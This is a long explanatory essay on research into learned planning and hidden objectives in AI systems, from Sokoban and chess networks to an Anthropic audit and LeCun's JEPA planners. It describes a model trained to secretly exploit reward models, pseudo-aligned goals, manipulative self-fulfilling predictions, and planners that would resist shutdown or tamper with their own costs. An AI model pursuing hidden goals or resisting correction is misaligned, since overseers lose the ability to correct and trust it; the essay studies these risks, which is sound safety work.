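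A probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy, which is strong evidence that the agent had a plan. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step lowers its reward by 0.1. It had apparently learned in training to stall until it had a better plan. The researchers found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and that forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

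The researchers didn't find a score for plans in the network. A probe trained to read a plan's value failed, and the levels where the network needed more thinking time weren't the ones where a standard search program had more options to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search as they define it and may instead keep improving a single plan.

Their edits also showed that changing a plan does little if the goal stays the same. When they forced a worse plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. This helps the network solve puzzles, but someone who wants to correct such a network may have to keep correcting it, since whatever produced the original plan is still there.

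A year later, the group published a much more detailed account, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They examined the 96 channels in which the network stores its hidden state, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of the channels directly represented the paths of the boxes or the agent, so they could read them without a probe. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

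The researchers could then follow how the network's weights build a plan:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets as the beginnings of paths.
2. Weights that link neighboring squares extend each path by a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same weights carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
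4. When two paths call for different directions on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The fourth step looks much more like a choice between plans than anything the group had found in 2024. They tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

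Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels serve as a learned value function, a measure of how good each move is. They also point out that, unlike the reward, these numbers don't reflect the length of a route. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so a long route was worth less than a short one. The agent usually takes the shorter route because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. An inspector who searched the network for a penalty on extra steps would find none, and might wrongly conclude that route length doesn't affect the agent's choice.

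On this basis, the researchers say they have shown that mesa-optimizers exist in agents. That is reasonable if "objective" covers anything that makes the network prefer one path to another. It fits less well with Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the objective to be explicitly represented. In this network, targets attract, obstacles repel, and the preference for short routes comes from timing, so the objective is partly in the activations and partly in how the process runs. The researchers found more than a plan, but they didn't find a cost function that someone could edit in one place.

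People can still edit the planning process. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 × 40 level. This edit made the network better at reaching the same goal, but none of the Sokoban studies gave a network a different goal or started with a network that had learned a harmful one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

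Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. The network was trained on search results from an earlier version, and it chooses a move after one pass through 15 layers. It has 109 million parameters, more than 80 times as many as the DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024.

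In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A strong human player would find the knight move by looking ahead to the checkmate, and the researchers wanted to know whether the network does something similar.

They used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original. If the network then gives the right move a lower probability, its choice depended on information stored at that square. In the example, patching h4 in the middle layers had a large effect, although the network was only choosing the knight's move.

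The pattern held across 22,500 puzzles. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the network's confidence, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move. This lowered confidence, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to about 37%.

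Researchers found a connection that carries information from the third move back to the first. It is a single number in one attention head, a component that moves information between squares. Setting this number to zero would reduce the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

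These percentages apply to unusually hard positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, because those were most likely to need look-ahead. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. In positions with two winning sequences, when he corrupted the squares that mattered for one, the network often switched to the other. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though his probes were much less accurate for the seventh. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. An inspector who knew only about this head would therefore misjudge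 how the network handles many other positions.

Both studies looked for future moves, not for what makes the network treat checkmate as good, and neither located an objective. Leela's network outputs an estimate of its chances of winning, drawing or losing because its designers trained it to. But the CoinRun critic was also trained to give an estimate, and that estimate implied a different goal from the one the actor pursued. Before reading Leela's estimate as a goal, researchers would have to test whether its choice of move depends on that estimate.

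### An audit for a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which the investigators, unlike the researchers in the game experiments, didn't know what they were looking for. Researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the learned scoring systems that developers use to train language models. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have certain odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained it to act on some of these preferences. It also acted on others that they hadn't trained it to exploit, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

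Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model to give revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

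The result shows that people can sometimes find a learned objective even when nobody has written it into the running system. It also suggests that success may depend heavily on access, although one failed team isn't enough to show that an outside audit can't work. The teams with the training data could find the invented documents, which described the reward models' preferences in plain language. The CoinRun training levels offered no similar clue because they were consistent with both goals.

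### The case that trained policies are safer anyway

A policy's being hard to read may matter less if the policy is unlikely to do anything very surprising. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that this is roughly the situation. Given enough computing power, a planner can find actions unlike any it has taken before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its reward function. A trained policy's behavior in a new situation depends on how well its network generalizes. Current networks almost certainly can't generalize arbitrarily far from their training data, so the policy should stay close to its past behavior.

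Millidge concluded from this that if unsafe behavior is rare in the training data, a bigger network and more computation should make the policy safer, because it will match the data more closely. He considered misgeneralization the main remaining risk. He also argued that designers can shape the policy through its data as well as its reward, and that sudden jumps in ability are less likely. It may be possible to give such a system a rough sense of human values, which he thought can't be done with a planner. But he was highly uncertain about what advanced systems would look like, and considered a mixture of the two designs most likely, relying mainly on trained policies.

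CoinRun partly supports him. The agent that ran past the coin did exactly what it had done in training, and was wrong only because the coin had moved. A planner that seriously misunderstood its goal could have done far stranger things. But staying close to past behavior is safe only if that behavior is safe in the new situation. If a hospital has moved, an agent that keeps driving to the old site is predictable but fails to get the patient to care.

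Readers who replied to the post mostly disputed the idea that trained policies will keep working this way. One objected that any behavior can be described as modeling a distribution, even that of a system that searches, so the description doesn't make a system harmless. This reader worried that developers would eventually learn to train networks that optimize more directly, since such networks would be more useful. Another argued that nobody knows what kind of network search requires, so Millidge was too confident that a single pass through a network leaves little room for it.

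DRC, the Sokoban network, repeats its computation and carries information from one tick to the next, so its ability to plan is compatible with Millidge's view of what search needs. Leela's chess network is a harder case for him because it looks ahead within a single pass, though its look-ahead seems to reach its limit at about the seventh move. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted DRC to larger boards in 2024, it solved winding corridor levels up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 on, no matter how much thinking time they gave it. Millidge would expect a limit of this sort, whereas a conventional search program could have kept going. But the researchers could easily move the limit once they understood the weights.

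A reader also doubted his claim that people could work out a policy's off-distribution behavior before deploying it. The claim rests on scaling laws, which predict how a network's performance improves with size and data. The reader replied that those laws describe performance on familiar data, and that nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations in which a policy might have to act. The same objection applies to the CoinRun agents, which did very well on new levels of the familiar kind. A curve fitted to those results would have predicted more success.

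Millidge contrasts a planner, which can find a dangerous solution by itself, with a policy that learns from a fixed set of solutions. In another reply, a reader argued that in reinforcement learning the agent collects its own data by trying things out, and more computing power mostly means more trying. If the agent comes across a dangerous solution that earns high reward, training will teach the policy to repeat it. To prevent this, someone would have to remove such solutions from the agent's experience, and the reader asked whether that would take any less work than removing them from a planner's search.

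## Whether built-in search prevents hidden objectives

The Sokoban network learned to plan although its designers had given it no search procedure. A designer worried about hidden objectives could build search in, to make the network less likely to learn its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this in 2019 and called it "hard-coded optimization". They made two claims for it, both based on theory rather than experiments.

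One claim is that built-in search might make a mesa-optimizer less likely to form. If programmers write the search procedure, the trained network only has to provide the objective. The more optimizing that procedure does, the less the network has to do, so a system with built-in tree search might gain less from learning its own search.

The other claim is about which objective the system ends up with. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective matches the training objective on past data but not in every later situation. An example is an agent trained to find doors that looks for red things instead, because every door in its training mazes was red. Ordinary training evaluates only the network's actions, so it doesn't correct a wrong objective that leads to good actions. With built-in search, programmers can write the objective themselves or train a separate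 network to predict the reward. Training corrects the reward network's wrong predictions, even those that would have led to good actions.

Another of their examples shows how training the objective directly could help. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent earns reward only for the light. An agent that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses would behave identically. But the reward arrives with the light, so a network trained to predict the reward would have to get the ten-second delay right. It could still learn "ten seconds after a press" instead of "lamp on", and its predictions would then be wrong if the bulb burned out. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the data still don't determine what a learned objective will be off-distribution, so training it directly doesn't guarantee alignment.

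### How much search training would add

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce search in the first place. An environment has N different situations, and each needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the remaining options (choosing one plan out of eight takes three bits). It can spend them on tuning the network's responses, but must divide that effort among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on giving the network a search procedure worth x bits, which the network can use in full in every situation. The best amount of learned search is

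`x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x)) / N + x]`

where f(x) can't exceed P. The paper leaves P and f open. If P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 10:

| Situations (N) | Learned search (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total bits per situation | Total without learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two situations, learned search is barely worth having. With 20, it doubles the total, and training spends its whole budget on it.

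Hubinger and colleagues don't include built-in search in this formula, so the calculations from here on are an extension of their model. Suppose programmers provide s bits of search that also work in full in every situation:

`x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x)) / N + x + s]`

Since s is a constant, it adds the same amount for every x, so x* doesn't change. With N = 20 and s = 6, the total rises from 10 to 16, but the best network still has 10 bits of its own search. In this version of the model, built-in search improves the system without making learned search less worthwhile.

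Built-in search reduces learned search only under a further assumption, such as that training stops once performance is good enough. Suppose 8 bits per situation are enough and N is 20. Tuning alone provides 5 bits, so without built-in search the network needs about 3.7 bits of learned search to reach 8. It needs more than 3 because learning to search uses up some of the tuning. With s = 2 it needs about 1.1 bits, and with s = 6 it needs none. This assumption suits tasks with a maximum score, such as a maze where an agent can't get a reward above 1 for reaching a door. It suits chess less well, because extra search can keep improving results against stronger opponents.

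The two searches might instead find mostly the same things, so that only the stronger one counts. The formula then contains the larger of x and s instead of their sum. With N = 20 and s = 6, the best choice is no learned search, which gives a total of 11, compared with 10 for a network that puts everything into its own search. With s = 4, having no learned search gives only 9, so the best x goes back up to 10, and a weak built-in search would not prevent the network from learning its own.

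All of these versions assume that training scores the network together with the built-in search. The chess program Leela is trained differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that tree search picks the moves in Leela's training games, and training then adjusts the network's move probabilities to match how often the search visited each move. The network has to match these frequencies without help from the search, so s drops out of its score and any look-ahead of its own is useful. This may be partly why Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the network, even though the complete engine has tree search built in. They didn't show that the network is a mesa-optimizer, but their result is evidence against the simple rule that built-in search makes learned look-ahead unnecessary.

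A planner can call its world model thousands of times for a single plan, so each call has to be quick. This need for speed may help the designers. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training then does more of the work in advance. But they also expect it to favor pseudo-aligned objectives in the mesa-optimizers that do form, since a convenient proxy takes less time to compute than the real objective.

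### A learned cost in the red-door maze

Suppose the maze planner's cost function is trained directly, on mazes where every door is red, and the planner learns "10 unless at something red", plus 1 for each step. Going left to the blue door costs 13 and going right to the red box costs 2, so the planner walks to the box, just as the trained policy might. There is no mesa-optimizer here, because the programmers wrote the search, but the system still has an objective that nobody intended.

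Built-in search lets the designers query the cost separately. They can test it on a blue door, with no maze to solve, and see that it returns 10, whereas a red door returns 0, so they know the goal is wrong. If the cost had returned 0 for the blue door and the planner had still gone to the right, they would look for the fault in the predictions or the search. With a policy, it is harder to tell a wrong goal from poor skill, because a policy that misses the blue door may be heading for something else or may just be bad at unfamiliar mazes.

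Langosco and colleagues could also query the critic of their CoinRun agent, but the actor didn't follow the goal that the critic's values suggested. In a planner, the search uses the same values that the query returns.

The cost function is also easy to query. An inspector can run it on thousands of pictures without building a maze for each one, and engineers can retrain it on blue doors without changing the search or the world model. But as with the policy, someone must first think to test it on blue doors.

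### Search inside the planner's parts

So far, the only search in the planner is the one its programmers wrote. LeCun's design also has several learned parts, and training could in principle produce another search inside any of them.

The costs that the critic estimates depend on what the system does later, so an accurate critic might have to solve a small planning problem to work out good future actions. It would use the answer only to make an estimate, but Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, points to a possible complication with temporal-difference learning, a common method in which the system uses its estimate for a state to choose actions and later corrects the estimate according to what happened. If the process of making the estimate could itself affect what happens, training might favor self-fulfilling estimates.

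A critic can cause trouble without containing any search. *H JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post about LeCun's design, argues that if the critic wrongly rates some strange situation favorably, the planner will actively search for such situations. This matters most for a system that can invent new technology, because its options would include situations unlike anything in the training data.

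The action proposer is a network that suggests plans for the search to consider, so the planner doesn't have to start with random ones. Training favors proposals that score well or resemble what the search chose before, so the proposer is selected directly for results. Suppose the maze planner again has the correct written cost function and would go left if it considered every plan. If the proposer suggests only standing still and going right, the planner stands still. If it suggests only ways of going right, the planner walks to the red box, even though its cost function is correct and readable.

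The proposer can't make the planner choose the red box over the blue door if plans for both are on the list. Engineers can therefore limit the proposer's influence by adding plans from another source and checking whether the planner's choice changes. Random plans would work for this in a small maze, but in a long task they would rarely be good enough to be chosen.

The configurator sets the planner's weights, so it could change what the planner pursues. Suppose engineers train it to make the robot deliver the hot pan quickly. Going straight past the person is three steps shorter than the detour, so the robot does it whenever the penalty for being close is below 3. Training for speed would push the penalty below that. The configurator could learn this without searching. A more capable one could learn to search for weights that produce fast deliveries, and it would then have an objective of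 its own that it pursued through the planner. A log of the weights would record the change, but an inspector might not realize that a penalty of 2.5 gives the person no protection on this route.

The world model has to predict whether the person will step aside. People act with goals in mind, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting them may require something like human judgment inside the model, including motives. A system that can reason about optimization could probably reuse that machinery to optimize for itself. The model might also need to predict other AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this a potentially fatal problem for using predictors safely, partly because people may not know that the model is doing it.

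Optimization inside a predictor can be harmless, though. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports signs of it in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that had learned to predict sequences generated by simple dynamical systems. Linear probes could read the next element of a sequence from the networks' activations, more accurately in deeper layers and when the network had seen more of the sequence. This is consistent with a network that gradually fits a small predictive model as it processes the sequence. That process improves the prediction, and the result doesn't suggest that the network was trying to bring anything about. A comment on *Self supervised learning and AGI safety* makes the same point using a program that looks for one string of text inside another, which also performs a search but which nobody considers dangerous.

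### Parts trained only to predict

Byrnes develops this into a general defense of world models. If training corrects a model only for its prediction errors, he argues, the model isn't selected for the effects of its predictions. In most such training, the model guesses an answer that is already settled, which he calls postdiction. For example, a language model might guess the next word of a text that someone wrote years ago. Its guess can't change that word, so the model has nothing to gain by trying to influence it.

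It also matters whether training uses backpropagation or trial and error. Suppose some parameter settings, θ, would cause the running program to corrupt the computer's memory, so that the recorded error F(θ) is lower than the true error f(θ). Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, uses the program's intended operations to calculate how f changes with θ, so it has no tendency to move towards such settings. Trial and error compares recorded errors, so it would keep any setting that lowered F.

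This defense fails if predictions can affect the data that later corrects them. Byrnes imagines people who secretly read a model's internal predictions about stock prices and act on them. In his example, prices often rise after the model predicts a fall, but rarely fall after it predicts a rise. Training therefore corrects mostly predictions of falls, and the model eventually stops making them. In an earlier post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he argued that such problems can arise whenever a system's inputs depend on its previous outputs or internal states.

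A commenter on that post thought that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, would largely avoid the worst version. If a model predicts that the EU will pass potato laws and the EU passes corn laws, the update makes "corn" more likely, regardless of which prediction would have been easier to make come true. Over time the model may settle on self-fulfilling predictions, but training doesn't search through all of them for the most accurate ones. This is a good reason to doubt that training would reward deliberate manipulation, though a self-fulfilling prediction can do damage without having been selected to.

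The defense can still work even though a planner constantly acts on its world model's predictions, because the action is one of the model's inputs. The model predicts what will happen if the robot goes left, and the robot's going left doesn't by itself make that prediction more accurate. Byrnes considers this arrangement acceptable because the model has access to the plans and actions that follow from its beliefs, although he expects it to make mistakes early in training.

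Engineers could remove this protection by training all the parts together. In LeCun's differentiable design, the planner calculates how to change its actions to lower the cost, and the same calculation could also be used to find cost-lowering changes to the world model's parameters. If engineers applied those changes, the model would learn predictions that make plans appear low-cost, such as that the person will always step aside. To prevent this, they would have to update the world model only on its prediction errors.

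A model may have goals even if training gives it no incentive to have them. In the comments on Byrnes's 2021 post, one reader argued that training might produce a model that tries to affect the world just because such a model is simpler. Byrnes found this plausible for a robot trained by reinforcement learning, which has to be able to plan anyway and could apply that ability to any simple goal. He thought a pure predictor would be simpler without the ability to plan in the real world, and would predict just as well. The reader suspected that this ability comes naturally with skills that prediction needs, such as searching over strategies. Byrnes disagreed, though he wasn't very certain. The reader's view seems stronger for a world model that has to predict people, since predicting their plans requires some representation of planning.

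Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most formal version of the defense. In their proposed system, explicit code makes the decisions and consults a learned predictor, which also estimates the risk of harm from each proposed action. Training the predictor must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never favors a version of the predictor because of what its predictions cause in the world. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also excludes releasing several saved versions and keeping the most accurate one, since that version may have made its own predictions come true. Developers may still add records of what happened to the data for a later training run.

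The paper also addresses the possibility that an inner optimizer forms by accident. Its main result is a bound:

`probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell`

`R_shell` is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training error. `C_bad` is the most that training can multiply such a share. If the largest share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that `R_shell` is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, whether or not an inner optimizer causes them. They expect `C_bad` to be small because training never directly rewards harmful consequences.

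The dispute about simplicity is about `C_bad`. If training favors simple networks, and networks with goals of their own tend to be simple, training could multiply the dangerous share many times without rewarding harm. The bound would still be correct, but it would be little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental connections of this sort, but their result assumes that the effect stays limited.

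Their result only partly covers a planner. It concerns harms that are unlikely to follow from one mistaken prediction, but a robot can burn someone by wrongly predicting their next step just once. The result also doesn't show that agents other people build around the predictor are safe. Byrnes was equally cautious about his own argument, writing that proving a world model harmless would be only an "infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole system is harmless. He expected a complete system of this kind to be dangerously misaligned by default.

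## The cost function: how much of the goal is written down

A planner pursues whatever its cost function favors, even if its world model has no goals. In the maze, the cost was a single line about steps and doors, so a reader could tell what the planner's goal was. A planner that works from camera images has to compute its cost from pixels. Designers have found several ways to do this, and a reader can learn much more about the goal from some than from others.

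### Three kinds of cost

The most readable cost function is a hand-written rule over named quantities. The robot with the hot pan had one that penalized steps and being close to a person, and anyone can use it to work out a plan's total penalty. But the robot also has to measure these quantities. A maze program stores the position of everything in the maze, while a kitchen robot relies on a network to find people in its camera images. If that network misses people who are sitting on the floor, the rule won't protect them, and someone who read only the rule wouldn't know.

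Designers can give the planner a picture of the result they want instead of naming quantities. The cost is then the distance between the predicted latent state and the picture's latent state. A reader can look at the picture, but can't tell which differences from it will raise the cost most.

The third option is to train a network to output the cost. It might learn from people's ratings, from recorded rewards, or from how long earlier runs took to get from one state to another. LeCun's critic is a cost of this kind. A reader can study the training data and query the network, but the data may fit several goals, as in the red-door mazes.

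### V-JEPA 2-AC and its goal photographs

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC is a working planner that uses goal images. JEPA, short for "joint-embedding predictive architecture", is LeCun's name for networks that predict latent states instead of pixels, and AC stands for "action-conditioned". Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it fill in hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the latent state changes when the arm moves. They used no labels for rewards, tasks or success, so this training didn't specify a goal.

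The goal comes in at run time, as a photograph. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

`E(a_1, ..., a_T) = || P(a_1, ..., a_T; s, z) − z_g ||_1`

Here `z` is the encoded camera image, `s` is the position of the arm and gripper, `P` is the predicted encoding after the actions, and `z_g` is the encoded goal photograph. The bars with the subscript 1 mean that the program subtracts one encoding from the other, number by number, and adds up the absolute values of the differences. Each encoding has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers.

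The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. In one set of tests, it planned one action ahead, sampling 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds. It replanned after every action, which took 16 seconds each time. Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a trained policy that also accepts goal images, after fine-tuning Octo to imitate the robot recordings.

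| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box it is holding | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The two systems were also trained on different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of planning. People did some of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks. They supplied three goal photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the planner pursued them in that order for 4, 10 and 4 steps. An inspector can easily read this sequence of goals, but only because people chose it.

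The formula is short, but its meaning depends on the encoder. Suppose an encoder described a scene with just two numbers, the position of a cup and the brightness of the table. One plan puts the cup exactly in place, but the arm's shadow changes the brightness by 4. Another leaves the cup 3 units short and casts no shadow. The costs are 4 and 3, so the planner chooses the second plan. If the encoder had recorded the cup's position on a scale twice as fine, the second plan would cost 6 and the planner would choose the first, even though the formula and the photograph had not changed. In V-JEPA 2-AC, training on video set the scale of all 360,448 numbers, and nobody decided how much a cup should count compared with a shadow.

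The formula also scores only the state at the end of the plan. It has no term for a person's hand in the path of the robot's arm, and a photograph of the desired result can't easily show what the robot should avoid on the way.

### When the distance points the wrong way

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a case where a cost of this type led the planner away from its goal. The planner was a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small system that also uses goal images, and it had to move through two simulated rooms joined by a door. It reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away.

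The fault was in the cost, not in the predictions. When Singh ran the predictor 75 steps ahead, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner never looks more than 25 steps ahead. The average latent distance rose from 15.9 for states less than 20 units apart to 20.0 for states 60 to 80 units apart, then stayed almost level, and fell slightly for the most distant states. An agent far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving farther away. In 26 of 37 failed runs, it finished farther from the goal than it had started.

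A linear probe could recover the agent's position almost perfectly, so the encoder had recorded it, but the plain distance mixed position with everything else. Singh then replaced only the cost function. One replacement used the probe to read off two positions and measured the distance between them, which amounts to a hand-written rule over a named quantity. The other was a small network trained on recorded runs to estimate how many steps separate two images. Singh tested the cost functions on both the reproduction and the weights that LeWorldModel's creators had released, using 50 distant goals for each test.

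| Cost | Goals reached, reproduction | Goals reached, original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between latent states | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The learned cost probably did best on the reproduction because it reflected the wall between the rooms. For states the same distance apart, it averaged 24% higher when the wall lay between them. The readable rule, the distance between positions, ignores walls, and a reader could notice this from the rule alone. To find out whether the network accounted for the wall, Singh had to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs of states. On the original weights, the readable rule did twice as well as the learned cost. These results come from one toy environment with a single training run per model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

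Others have tried to improve the distance measure by changing the encoder. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, trained an encoder so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other, counting each step as 1. The best version succeeded in 71% and 96% of trials in two settings with a wall and 63% in mazes, compared with 55%, 89% and 54% for the best encoder trained in the ordinary way, on predictions.

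They warn that the new distances are probably inaccurate for states far apart, partly because their method discounts later steps. If each step counts 0.98 times as much as the one before, going from 10 to 11 steps away from the goal adds 0.82 to the cost, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.13. Noise in training can easily hide a difference that small.

Work from this summer continues in both directions. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes Temporal-Distance-JEPA, a method that learns a cost from recorded runs and uses it to rank predicted outcomes. According to *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), the method also uses what it learns about progress to train the representation. That paper's own method, SCALE, keeps the plain distance and adjusts only the representation, so that the distance better reflects selected differences in the task. An inspector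 can at least see that a separate cost network is a part to test, but if engineers build the cost into the encoder, the planner's code contains the same simple distance as before.

### What LeCun's intrinsic cost would have to recognize

LeCun's design also needs an intrinsic cost that people write and the system can't change. Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knows how to write one that would make a very capable system controllable or kind. Some of LeCun's examples, such as a battery level or a dangerous temperature, are easy to measure. But his 2022 paper also suggests a cost that falls when the robot perceives joy in nearby people or receives praise, and rises when people are in pain, and no sensor measures joy.

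The 2022 paper doesn't explain how the robot would detect such things, so Byrnes works out a plausible method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether someone nearby was happy, in pain, praising the robot and so on. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The cost would then be fixed, as LeCun requires, but it would still be learned, and freezing it would preserve its mistakes.

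Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they constantly thank it. The network might score this scene highly. He sees no strong reason to expect the AI to avoid everything of this kind, though he isn't predicting this particular outcome.

A planner makes such mistakes more dangerous because it searches for low costs. The network might judge ordinary scenes well but give far too good a score to a film of happy people with a strange texture added, and the AI would have a reason to make that film and keep watching it. Correcting the fixed intrinsic cost wouldn't be enough, because the critic has learned only from situations the robot has already been in. It may rate a new situation as good even though the intrinsic cost would be high there.

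Cost terms that are easy to write can cause trouble too. A robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. Deleting the battery term wouldn't solve this, because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls resources. Byrnes points out that this includes useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell. The social drives would have to outweigh these incentives, and LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases. Human brains show that such drives are possible, but according to Byrnes, how they work is an open problem.

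### LeCun's replies

In August 2025, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that AI systems need two main guardrails, submission to humans and empathy, along with many simple ones, such as not running people over. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes the post. The simple guardrails answer part of Byrnes's argument well. To avoid hitting people, a system has to find them and predict where they will be, but it doesn't have to recognize joy, and engineers can check its estimates against measured distances. Such guardrails might provide most of the protection a kitchen robot needs. But submission and empathy are the sort of drives that Byrnes wants someone to specify, and LeCun's post only names them.

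LeCun also proposed building AI systems so that they can only work towards objectives people give them, subject to the guardrails. That would rule out a drive like hunger, but not the incentives for self-protection that the given objectives create. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his Harvard lecture, where he listed curiosity as an intrinsic objective that could help a system improve its world model.

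His other reply is that engineers will make AI safe by iteration. In a passage quoted in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compares worrying about superhuman AI alignment today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects gradual refinement, as with cars and airplanes, and accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people. He made the airplane comparison again at a 2025 session summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Iteration answers the objection that nobody can write the right cost function today, as long as tests expose the errors and people can fix them. That seems a reasonable expectation for a robot that people can switch off.

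Byrnes doubts that it holds for a very capable planner. If engineers correct the score of one strange scene, others will still have wrong scores, and the search can find those next. The AI with the film would also have a reason to stop people from turning the film off. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable these systems will be when they first make serious errors.

*H JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes adding an "altruism controller" that reconfigures the actor when its plans aren't social enough. The post concedes that this controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could change even the "immutable" intrinsic cost.

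### Why a guardrail scores predictions

A planner has to choose an action before it can observe the real next state, `s'`, so a guardrail `G` that influences the choice must score the predicted state, `G(M(s, a))`.

Suppose `G` is 20 when the robot is within a meter of a person and 0 otherwise. The world model predicts a gap of 1.2 meters, so the plan gets no penalty. Then the person leans back and the gap shrinks to 0.8 meters. The robot can apply `G` to its new camera image and get a penalty of 20, which will affect its next plan and may help train the critic. But by then it is already holding a hot pan too close to the person. An inspector who checked the log would find that the chosen plan satisfied the guardrail.

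A guardrail trained only on real images has another weakness, because the planner applies it to predicted states, which may not resemble the encoding of any real image. Singh measured this effect for the learned cost, whose average error on the original LeWorldModel weights was 10.4 frames for real states and 18.0 for predicted ones. The error was hardly higher for predicted states on the reproduction, which had a more accurate predictor. Training the cost on predicted states as well reduced the gap to 11% on the original weights, but the planner still reached only 34% of the distant goals.

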